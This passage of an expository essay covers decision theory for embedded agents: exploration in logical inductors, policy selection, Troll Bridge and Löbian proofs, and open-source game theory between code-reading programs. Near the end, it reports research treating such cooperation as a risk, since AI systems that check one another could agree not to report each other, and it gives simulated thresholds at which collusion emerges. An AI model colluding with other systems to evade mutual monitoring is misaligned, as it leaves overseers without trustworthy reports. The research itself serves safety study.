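The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but it gets far more if the inductor expects it to take the 5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own inductor, so the predictor and the agent have exactly the same information. Before the division by 1,000, which keeps payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 105, while one that reliably took the 10 would get about 10.

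Suppose the agent starts by taking the 5 almost always, and the inductor gives the 5 a probability of 0.99. On an ordinary day the agent gets 5 + 99 = 104. On a day when it explores, it takes the 10 and gets 10 + 99 = 109, because the inductor had not predicted the exploration and still gave the 5 its usual probability. The agent learns that the 10 pays 5 more and starts taking it regularly. The inductor then learns to expect the 10, and the large reward disappears. When the inductor gives the 5 a probability of only 0.01, the agent gets 11 for taking the 10 and 6 for an exploratory 5, so it has no reason to change back. It has correctly learned the effect of departing from its habit, but it never learns what a different habit would have paid.

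The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the agent plays against a similarly powerful agent that tries to imitate it. If both start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's occasional exploratory defections and cooperates anyway. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent then gets 3 instead of 2, so it learns to defect more often. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent treats the opponent's change as unrelated to its own, and both end up with 1. In this respect the probabilistic agent does worse than the proof-based agent, which cooperated with its copy because it proved that if it cooperated, its copy would too.

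Demski and Garrabrant later gave a more familiar example. In a world where everyone explores, someone applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, even if they thought they could get away with it, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might be very profitable, because the interviewer may not predict it or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. A policy of stealing would fail, because the interviewer would notice the disposition and hire someone else. An applicant who learned about theft only from random thefts would therefore overestimate its value.

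Researchers kept adjusting the method. Posts that cite *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* include *Density Zero Exploration* from August 2017, *Predictable Exploration* from October 2017, and *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* from March 2018. Exploring less often would reduce the losses from exploration, but it wouldn't by itself make exploratory actions more predictable.

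### Keeping a secret from a better predictor

Garrabrant gave the predictor much more computing power than the agent, so that the predictor could foresee exploration. He found that the agent could still fail if it had information the predictor lacked.

A card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe shows why. Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that her card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's own losses depend on his accuracy, so he does best to state what he really believes. If Alice shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half each time and she loses 25 cents. Before the deal, Alice would like to commit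 to hiding her card, but once she holds a low one, she does better to show it.

In Garrabrant's version, a random bit b_n, equally likely to be 0 or 1, takes the place of the card. The bits are statements that PA cannot settle. The agent's inductor learns each bit in time for the decision. The predictor has a separate inductor, whose probabilities are Q_n, and learns the bits much later. It is otherwise very powerful, and it knows exactly what the agent would do for each possible value of the bit. The payoff is:

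```
U_n = ( A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0) ) / 1000
```

When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward to the extent that the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. Leaving out the division by 1,000 and any exploration, the possible policies pay as follows:

| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
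| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the 5 if the bit is 0, the 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take the 10 if the bit is 0, the 5 if it is 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

If the agent did not know the bit, the predictor would foresee its exploration, so the agent would find that taking the 5 brought the large reward and would learn to take it. (Garrabrant's text has "10" here, but his reasoning leads to the 5.) An agent that knows the bit takes the 10 in both cases and averages 10 instead of 57.5. When the bit is 0, the prediction is multiplied by 0, so the agent sees no reason to give up the 10. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what it would have done if the bit were 0, which it can no longer influence.

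Garrabrant argued that even if the agent makes the best of each situation it actually faces, it would reject this way of choosing if asked a little earlier. Before it learns the bit, it can foresee that it will take the 10 either way, and it would prefer to commit to the 5 or switch to a different decision theory. He thought this was a bad sign for any theory, and especially for our ability to understand what an agent using it would do. He also denied that the problem was contrived. People often accept a small social disadvantage to act the same way whether or not they know a secret, so that they can keep the secret when they have one, and he wrote that poker is "all about this phenomenon".

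Updateless decision theory was meant for such cases. A Bayesian agent can set aside what it has observed and choose the policy that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it started with. The prior already covers every possibility the agent will ever consider, so it gives sensible odds for both values of the bit and for the consequences of each.

A logical inductor has no such starting point. Its first prices are crude, and they improve as it runs more traders and is given more theorems. Returning it to a state from before it learned the bit would also erase most of what it had learned about everything else, including how the predictor works. Garrabrant mentions that an earlier design, universal inductors, tried to provide something like a prior, but he reports that it doesn't work for this purpose. Demski and Garrabrant make the more general point that an agent smaller than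 its world must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self didn't know enough to make all its decisions in advance.

### Why not go back to proofs?

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, replied to Garrabrant that an agent with a halting oracle takes the $10, even without the chicken rule, if it looks first for proofs of the best outcome. He concluded that at least the first obstacle was "about the approximation, not the thing being approximated". On this view, the trader can keep the agent taking the $5 because of a defect in logical inductors, and the ideal of choosing by proof is unaffected.

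Eisenstat agreed about the example. He thought ideas from proof-based agents would fit quite naturally into logical induction. The designer could require the inductor to obey propositional logic at every stage and to give probability 1 to anything already proved. This would block the rich trader's trick. PA quickly proves that taking the 10 pays 1, so the inductor would have to give a probability of exactly zero to the agent taking the 10 and getting 0. The expected payoff given that the agent takes the 10 could not fall below 1, as long as taking it had nonzero probability.

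But Eisenstat said the five-and-ten problem was only an illustration. The researchers wanted agents for decision problems in which one can't prove what an action leads to, at least with the computing power available, and wants "to use inductive generalizations instead". He would have liked to reuse more from the proof-based work, but this seemed to him a different kind of problem that would need new ideas.

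His reply is unusually direct evidence of why the researchers changed their methods. Told that the older agent handled the example better, he answered that an agent can't always find a proof, as when it has to bet on a remote digit of pi. He did not claim that probabilities had solved the problem of untaken actions or that real AI systems would avoid proofs. The comment is only one participant's account, written in 2017 after logical induction existed, but it describes the same gap in proof-based agents that Soares and Fallenstein had identified before they had a theory to fill it.

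### Plugging strategies into a model of the world

In late 2016, before Garrabrant's post, researchers at MIRI had already tried to avoid exploration with a design called asymptotic decision theory. Its agent considers a list of possible models of its situation, called embedders. An embedder is a function that takes a strategy as its input and gives the resulting payoff, so the agent can plug in a strategy that it never uses and ask the inductor what the result would be. It makes each decision in three steps:

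1. It tests each embedder by plugging in its own program. If the expected payoff doesn't match the payoff it expects in the real world, it rejects the embedder.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff.
3. It selects the embedder that promises the most and follows the best strategy for it.

The last step is deliberately optimistic. If an embedder predicts too high a payoff, the agent's actual payoff falls short, and the embedder should fail the test in later rounds.

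The design succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent gets $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that the predictor gives to its taking one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both. An exploring agent learns to take both, because the predictor can't foresee its random choices and taking both always appears to earn $1,000 more. The new agent can consider the policy "always take one box" and see that the predictor would come to expect it, so it takes one box and gets close to $1,000,000.

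It is less clear that the design works elsewhere. With an infinite list of embedders, optimism can be disastrous. If pressing a button gives the agent an electric shock, there is always another embedder in which one more press ends the shocks and the button then gives rewards forever, so the agent keeps pressing. The design also treats each choice separately and doesn't naturally handle plans with several steps. And the agent doesn't choose updatelessly when it already knows the fact it should ignore.

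The researchers set the design aside for a time because of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If an agent uses an embedder in which the opponent learns to respond to whatever strategy the agent plugs in, "always go straight" looks excellent, because the opponent would learn to swerve. If both agents reason this way, they crash. A 2018 re-examination suggested that this argument had confused an opponent who considers only one embedder with one who considers several. Others answered that a crash was still possible with a different embedder, and whether they were right seemed to depend on which embedders the theory allowed.

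The same discussion revealed an error in the original proof that the agent would do at least as well as every strategy on its list. Suppose the agent scores 1 for making the same move as an opponent who always chooses left or right with the same odds as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" each score 1, so the original agent could mix them evenly, and it would then match its opponent only half the time. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a post from October 2018, proves a more limited guarantee. If the agent learns its payoffs and certain other conditions hold, its average shortfall per round tends to zero. The title indicates that the result applies where evidential and causal decision theory agree, not to the cases that had led researchers to look for a new theory.

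### Choosing a policy before knowing too much

A simpler repair has the agent choose using an earlier state of its beliefs, even though that state is not a proper prior. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, runs the logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent therefore decides early how it will use what it learns later.

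Let f(n) be a number much smaller than *n*, such as the logarithm of *n*. The agent for problem *n* works as follows:

```
m        = f(n)
best_n   = the policy p with the highest E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
policy_n = a random policy if the agent is exploring, otherwise best_n
A(n)     = policy_n(P_n)
```

The *x* in the second line stands for a problem whose exact number is uncertain under the early inductor. The number *n* may be too large for the inductor to assign useful probabilities to statements about it after only *m* stages, so the agent estimates how well a policy would do on any problem whose early stage is *m*. The list of available policies grows with *n*, but slowly enough that the early inductor's estimates stay accurate.

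This agent learns to take the $10, because exploration eventually corrects its estimate of what each policy earns. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it takes one box if the predictor runs for long enough to work out which policy the agent chose. The predictor then responds to the whole policy, and a policy of taking one box earns the most. Exploration also misleads the agent less than before. The agent's early inductor can't predict which policy the agent will try at random, but a predictor that runs for longer can, so the agent learns what a policy earns when others expect it.

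Demski's method also handles counterfactual mugging, to which Garrabrant had compared his hidden-bit problem. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid if asked. Demski replaces the coin with a mathematical fact the agent can work out later. As long as the early inductor can't yet compute that fact, the agent chooses to pay, because the policy of paying has the higher expected value at that stage. By the same reasoning, an agent that chooses its policy before the hidden bit arrives should be able to take the 5 or the 10 according to the bit.

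The choice of f also matters when an agent's existence depends on its policy. Someone who wants flowers planted builds an agent with an arbitrary goal, but runs it only after checking that its code will predictably plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but it would rather plant them than never have existed. It should therefore choose to plant them, but it will do so only if it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists. If its starting axioms or first observations already imply its existence, even a very early choice is too late.

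Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight, although he thought it solved more problems cleanly than any other known trick. His method offers no guidance on how to choose f. If f grows too quickly, the early inductor already knows the fact that the agent should ignore. If f grows slowly, the agent chooses its policy using very immature beliefs and takes much longer to behave sensibly. For example, if f is the base-2 logarithm, an agent facing problem number one million would use the inductor's twentieth stage, and it would not reach the thousandth stage until the problem number had more than 300 digits.

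Readers of the post looked for a way around this trade-off. One asked whether the agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the very start and decide then what to do. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise such problems. Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much could hand control to beings we don't think of as existing, while one that ignores too little could miss opportunities to cooperate. Martín Soto added that extra stages only move the problem. The agent's beliefs are chaotic early on, when it has taken in too little information, and compromised once it has taken in too much. Nobody can say in general where to stop without already knowing which information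 the agent will want.

Policy selection also fixes the agent's policy permanently. A good policy might include thinking about better ones, but Demski wanted an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy without conflicting with its earlier choices, and he doubted that this approach would produce one. The approach did suggest a different view of counterfactuals. An agent that conditions on its policy at an early stage sees the world almost as an outsider does, with the outcome depending on which policy it plugs in. Each stage gives it a different view, and none is clearly the correct one. Demski also thought that the agent would still fail the Troll Bridge problem, however slowly f grew.

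## Troll Bridge: a failure shared by proof-based and probabilistic agents

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent chooses whether to cross a bridge. It gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying put. A troll under the bridge knows how the agent reasons and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as an inconsistency in its own logic. The agent then gets −10. Demski described the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019). He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks the troll story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

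Eisenstat had used the same idea without a troll in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Demski's post showed that it applies much more widely, defeating both a standard proof-based agent that handles the five-and-ten problem correctly and agents that weigh probabilities.

### A proof that the bridge will explode

One can write the world and the proof-based agent as follows:

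```
U():
    return 0      if A() = stay
    return 10     if A() = cross and PA is consistent
    return −10    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent

A():
    for each payoff u, first 10 and then 0:
        return cross if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = u"
        return stay  if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = u"
    return stay
```

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA proves B by way of Löb's theorem:

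1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. According to its code, it does so only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. Either payoff conflicts with B, so PA proves that the agent does not cross. By the principle of explosion, PA then also proves that crossing pays 10, which is the first thing the agent checks. PA can verify that this check succeeds, so it proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
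4. The troll blows up the bridge when PA is inconsistent, so the payoff is −10.
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can carry out these steps itself, so it proves "if B is provable, then B".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

PA also proves that staying pays 0, so the agent stays.

The order of the first two steps matters. Demski's text first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a comment that this is not valid in general. With the order above, no assumption is still open when the theorem is applied.

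If PA is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the bridge is safe and the agent has given up 10. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, when it arguably ought to be unsure. He does not object to the refusal itself, since a proof-based agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. As in Eisenstat's example, the agent also reasons as if its choice could make PA inconsistent.

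Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard test case for evidential decision theory. A lesion makes people likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking because smokers are more likely to have the lesion, although abstaining would not remove it. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency would make the agent cross and also make the troll destroy the bridge. The proof-based agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows, so it treats its own choice as evidence about the cause of that choice. Demski concludes that it behaves much like an evidential agent.

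### The same proof with probabilities

An agent that can balance risks ought to do better. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to its logic being faulty. Crossing then seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and staying is worth 0. But Demski shows that a probabilistic agent still refuses to cross if it fully believes whatever its logic proves. His agent works like this, where P is its probability:

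```
if P(cross) = 0:    cross
if P(stay) = 0:     stay
otherwise take the action with the higher expected payoff,
    and stay if there is a tie
```

The first two lines are a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line makes the agent cross. That would happen only if the agent's logic had ruled out crossing, in which case crossing would show that the logic was wrong.

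1. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It believes the proof, so it doesn't expect more from crossing than from staying. It must therefore have crossed because of the first line, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if the logic proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
4. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing leads to −10.

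The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing, no matter how unlikely it considers a fault in its logic. The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion's payoff were −0.000001, a sensible agent would cross unless it were at least 99.99999% sure of an explosion, but this agent would still refuse to cross.

These beliefs are coherent, which makes the mistake hard for the agent to detect. The agent can assign a 1% probability to its logic being faulty, as long as it assigns at most 1% to crossing and expects to cross only if its logic is faulty. An agent that keeps left because it believes only a damaged machine would go right has beliefs with the same structure. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) restates the problem for any utility maximiser that computes its counterfactuals from conditionals, and also concludes that the agent refuses to cross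 whatever its prior beliefs.

Researchers had turned to probabilities partly to handle bets that proofs cannot settle. Crossing the bridge is such a bet, so a probabilistic agent should have had an advantage. It loses that advantage because the argument from Löb's theorem requires only one link between proof and action: if crossing were proved disastrous, the agent could not cross for a good reason. An agent that fully believes whatever it sees proved meets that condition, even if it is unsure about everything else.

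### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

Letting the agent try the bridge through random exploration does not avoid the problem, because the Löbian argument still works. The troll for an exploring agent also blows up the bridge on exploration steps, since exploring is another way of crossing without judging it to be a good idea. Demski argues that this extension is fair because exploration so closely parallels the chicken rule.

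Demski also claims that the argument applies to an agent that uses a logical inductor and faces a series of bridges. Such an agent might cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. He left out the derivation because it is more complicated, so his post supports this case less than the others.

If the troll punishes exploration, an agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning may also conclude that bridges are dangerous and never learn to cross. Demski doesn't count this as Troll Bridge, because an agent that starts out optimistic will cross, get 10 and keep crossing. If the troll instead punished every agent without a record of successful crossings, no agent could ever build up such a record, so staying put would not be a mistake. In the actual Troll Bridge problem,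 the agent could cross safely if it reasoned differently.

All of Demski's examples depend on some version of the chicken rule. He calls this a "catch-22", because dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, while keeping it exposes the agent to another kind of Löbian proof. He suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might provide another way to reject spurious proofs, but allows that Troll Bridge might just be too hard.

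### Is the agent really making a mistake?

Some readers thought the argument relied on logical omniscience. One of them wrote that a realistic agent doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe, because a 99% estimate is enough reason to cross. Demski replied that an uncertain agent still accepts proofs, so its estimate changes once it sees the Löbian proof.

The same reader then sharpened the objection. If "proves" means "provable in PA", step 2 fails, because a proof may exist that the agent hasn't found, and the agent may cross based on its estimate. If "proves" means "found by the agent's own search", step 2 holds, but the search covers only finitely many proofs, so Löb's theorem in its usual form does not apply. Demski accepted the second reading and pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem. That answer is reasonable, since Critch had dealt with the same difficulty for FairBot,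 but it requires additional assumptions about the search, because a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof. The objection therefore shows that an agent might cross before it has found the proof, but not that it could keep crossing afterwards.

The agent could also stop thinking before it reaches the dangerous proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs were still poor, and the designer would need a rule for when to stop. Demski had similar doubts about an agent that discards a harmful conclusion and returns to its earlier beliefs, because knowing that it has gone back can reveal what it was trying to forget.

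Armstrong objected that the argument depends on arbitrary details of the agent's code. If the proof-based agent's last line were "return cross", the derivation would fail, because the agent could cross without having proved anything about crossing. Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also punishes an agent that reaches its last line. This restores the argument but weakens one of Demski's complaints, since the agent no longer seems to control whether PA is consistent. Demski defends designing a troll around each agent, which may seem unfair, by arguing that each troll should punish only reasons that supporters of the decision theory under test would themselves consider bad.

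Not all supporters agree that the agent has gone wrong. One reader observed that its reasoning sounds sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. This is correct from the outside, since anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion.

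Demski used an example from chess to argue that the agent's reasoning is flawed. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so the sacrifice will fail. Demski's critic replied that such caution can be sensible, since someone whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to avoid moves that need precise play afterwards. Demski agreed, but still thought it crazy to judge a move bad solely because one would play badly after it, when the only evidence of playing badly is having made a bad move.

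By the end of the exchange, he granted that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player, because it never takes a risk that it can't rule out. He did not say the same of the probabilistic agent, which can take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to be certain of disaster. This distinction seems right, because whether the proof-based agent is irrational depends on a contested view about what it can control, while the probabilistic agent turns down a bet that is excellent by its own estimate of how reliable its logic is.

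Demski said that the problem might matter if alien superintelligences were "trolling human-made AGI", which was not high on his list of concerns. He used the example because it is easier to work out what a theory of counterfactuals implies in a simple case, even an outlandish one, than in a realistic one.

### Appel's loosely logical agent

Before Demski's post, people were already discussing the problem and doubting whether it affected logical inductors. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money traded to make the agent cross. Demski thought such a trader would immediately lose its influence if the inductor's probabilities jumped to 100% as soon as a statement was proved. He was less sure about an inductor whose probabilities rise quickly rather than immediately after a proof.

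Alex Appel worked through the question in a 2018 post, *passing troll bridge*. In Appel's version, crossing safely is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.5. If the agent crosses while exploring, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Appel agreed that an inductor whose probabilities jump to 100% would probably end up refusing to cross.

The standard logical inductor also appeared to fail, for a less obvious reason. It limits each trader's bets so that the trader can't lose more than its budget in any outcome that the proofs found so far haven't ruled out. Once a statement is proved, a bet on it can't lose in any remaining outcome, so the limit no longer restricts that bet. Even a trader with a small budget can then buy as many shares in the statement as it can name and outweigh all the other traders. A proof that crossing is disastrous would therefore change the price so that the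 agent could no longer cross for a good reason, and the argument from Löb's theorem needs this step.

This also affects the five-and-ten problem. Garrabrant had argued that a rich trader would hold down the estimated value of the $10 forever. Appel concluded that this argument was invalid, because if a proof appears that taking the $10 yields $10, a small trader can bet on that proof without limit and outweigh the rich one. Appel also suspected that the order in which proofs arrive could push any logical inductor towards either bill.

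To get the agent across the bridge, Appel capped the number of shares a trader can move at one time, based on the trader's wealth. The cap applies even to bets on proved statements. He then gave a large budget to a trader called the enforcer, which makes conditional bets that crossing will succeed. The enforcer starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents and would spend all its money by the time the price reached 50.5 cents. As long as it has enough money, the expected payoff of crossing stays above 0.505. The agent crosses because the payoff of staying is only 0.5.

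Other traders can try to push the price down by selling shares to the enforcer. But each share they sell for about half a dollar pays a full dollar whenever the agent crosses without exploring, so the sellers lose money on average. If a proof of disaster did appear, the cap would stop traders from making unlimited bets on it, and the agent would keep crossing. The statement "If disaster is provable, then disaster follows" is therefore no longer true, so the Löbian argument cannot begin.

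The design has several weaknesses. Appel did not prove that the enforcer keeps its lead, but relied on a conjecture that a gambler who keeps making losing bets against a much richer opponent will very probably never catch up. He also had to assume that news of explosions doesn't reach the traders disproportionately often. And the modified process no longer strictly meets the definition of a logical inductor in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), because a trader whose bets grow fast enough can exploit the delay between a proof and the resulting change in price. Appel reported that the good properties proved in that paper still hold, but he called his solution "horribly hacky" and expected the true solution not to use exploration.

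In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an April 2021 post, Demski complained that this looseness is unprincipled. By the ordinary standards for beliefs, an agent should close the gap between what it has seen proved and what it believes, because the gap costs it money. Closing the gap improves the agent's beliefs but makes its decisions much worse. The theory of belief gives no reason to leave the gap open, so the designer is in effect asking the agent to "hang loose in this one case".

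### Two estimates that agree without being the same

Demski wanted an agent that fully believes proofs and still crosses. Eisenstat had long seen Troll Bridge as a reason to give an agent separate counterfactual estimates instead of deriving them from conditional probabilities. Demski resisted this for years because he didn't see how anyone could identify the correct counterfactuals. He later accepted Eisenstat's answer that nobody has to identify them. Probability theory requires only that a person's beliefs about the weather fit together, not that they be any particular beliefs, and a theory of counterfactuals could work the same way.

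Demski argued that an agent's counterfactual estimates should equal its conditional estimates, because otherwise someone can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that the agent accepts although together they can lose it money and never gain it any. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's conditional estimate of an action's payoff is 4 and its counterfactual estimate is 6. Before deciding whether to act, it is willing to sell a ticket for a little over 4. The ticket pays whatever the action pays, and any sale of it is void if the agent doesn't take the action. While deciding, the agent values the same ticket at 6 and buys it back for a little less. It loses nearly 2 if it takes the action and gains nothing if it doesn't, because both sales are then void. According to Demski, Eisenstat eventually accepted the argument.

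This seems to lead back to evidential decision theory, which fails at the bridge. Demski avoids this by requiring the conditional and counterfactual estimates to agree in situations that really arise, while letting them differ in hypothetical ones. Suppose both estimates are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this agent, because the estimates match. The Löbian argument starts by supposing that the agent's logic proves crossing leads to disaster. Under that supposition, the conditional estimate for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual estimate can stay at 10. The agent then crosses because it expects a good result, the troll has no reason to act, and the agent gets 10. The supposition therefore no longer implies disaster, so the proof fails and the conditional estimate never actually falls.

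A troll could punish any agent whose two estimates differ. Demski replied that such a troll would punish everyone who decides differently from evidential decision theory. An evidential agent doesn't cross the bridge either, so no agent could collect the 10 and the problem would no longer reveal a mistake.

It is hard to make the estimates agree in practice without forcing them to. Demski illustrates this with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1 and the large one may hold $10. Some traders treat the prediction as fixed and always expect two boxes to pay $1 more than one. Others expect one box to pay $10 and two boxes to pay $1. If the agent takes one box and finds $10, the first group concludes that two boxes would have paid $11. The agent never observes what two boxes would have paid that time, so the price for taking two boxes can stay near $11, and the second group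 loses its money even though it is right.

Conditional bets would avoid this, because they are void when the agent doesn't take the action. But ordinary conditional bets respond to proofs, which brings back the failure at the bridge. Demski wanted a new kind that doesn't respond to proofs in this way. This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even where it is well defined, which he acknowledged was radical. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought someone had once worked out something similar for logical induction, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it.

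His proposal, like Appel's, loosens the tie between proof and action. But under his, the agent's beliefs follow proofs completely, and only its choice of action is partly independent of them. The Newcomb example gives a separate reason for this independence. A reader pointed out that an agent could still learn something like logic inside its counterfactual estimates and become vulnerable again. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern, and that the wrong initial distribution of money among the traders could have the same effect.

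Demski wrote in 2021 that he had felt for about a year that the problem was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics, but that he had not constructed a theory of this kind. None appears to have been published since. Later work addresses related questions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's theorem, which changes how the agent reasons but leaves open how it should evaluate actions. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study when agents that maximise expected utility preserve their own properties over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an equilibrium for agents whose policies may depend on one another, but it assumes a "commonly agreed upon method for evaluating counterfactual behaviors", which Demski's theory was supposed to supply.

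## What was kept from the proof-based work, 2017 to 2026

Researchers have not settled how an agent should handle the Troll Bridge problem, but they kept much of the proof-based work. They still use its central result, that programs can cooperate by proving theorems about each other. They also still ask how an agent should think about a decision that its own code determines, and when it can trust the decisions it will make later. Many no longer assume that an agent needs proofs, or even a correct account of the actions it doesn't take, to choose well.

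### Programs that read each other's code

FairBot's cooperation with its copy became a starting point for open-source game theory, the study of games between players who can read each other's code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) apply the idea to human institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. They show that some designs cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and list ten open problems. They consider game theory poorly equipped for this setting because the outcome of even a single game is often hard to predict.

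One of the ten problems concerned two programs with opposite defaults. DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when they meet:

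1. The programs never mention payoffs, so "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels to them. The proof system is PA with two extra symbols for the actions. An axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which.
2. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and it turns the statement that DupocBot tries to prove into the one that CupodBot tries to prove. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
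4. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect although DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates. The system proves only truths, so both searches fail.

DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. The result holds for this proof system, whereas Critch and colleagues allowed any extension of PA that met certain efficiency conditions.

Some other pairings remain open because of a difficulty that had already arisen with PrudentBot. A program's action may depend on its failure to find a proof, and its opponent may then need a proof of that failure. For some searches, that proof must be longer than the search allows. Consider a program that searches, up to a length limit *k*, for a proof that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because finding it would make the program cooperate, and the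 proof's conclusion would be false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. A proof of this failure would also be a proof that the program defects, so if it fit within the limit, the search would have found it and succeeded.

CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. DupocBot would cooperate with it if DupocBot could prove, within its own limit, that CupodTrollBot's search for evidence that its opponent is CupodBot finds none. How long that proof must be is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues trace the question to an unsolved problem in logic, which is how long a proof the system needs to show that it has no contradiction of a given length. PrudentBot could switch to the stronger system PA+1, but for a program with a search limit, the only option is a higher limit.

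They checked all of this in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies each step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months, but people chose the definitions and theorems. This fits the Open Philanthropy adviser's forecast that capable systems would use logic when it was useful without being built as theorem provers.

Barasz and colleagues had treated cooperation as a success, but Duclaux and colleagues treat it mainly as a risk, because some safety methods depend on AI systems checking one another, and two systems that can verify each other's intentions might agree not to report each other. They therefore studied how much information each program needs about its opponent. A program receives a list of possible opponents with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code, and it cooperates if the total probability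 of those it would cooperate with is high enough. In simulated populations of eight kinds of program, with that threshold set at 0.8, no programs cooperated when their information removed 47% of the uncertainty about their opponents. At 48%, every population ended in full cooperation. When the programs required certainty, cooperation required complete transparency. These figures come from a small, hand-picked set of programs, and a few of the pairings depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem in logic, but they suggest that programs can collude without seeing each other's full code.

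### Cooperation by simulation and by reading

Programs can also cooperate without using proofs. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent without starting an endless chain of simulations. With some small probability, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates immediately. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

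If the small probability is 1%, a chain runs to about a hundred simulations on average. This takes far less computation than searching through all proofs of even moderate length, and the program needs no logic. However, an opponent that always defects exploits the program 1% of the time, whereas no program ever exploits FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues call the two approaches "two sides of the same coin", since a completed simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does. For most practical purposes Oesterheld's program seems the better design, and it weakens the case that cooperation between transparent programs requires Löb's theorem.

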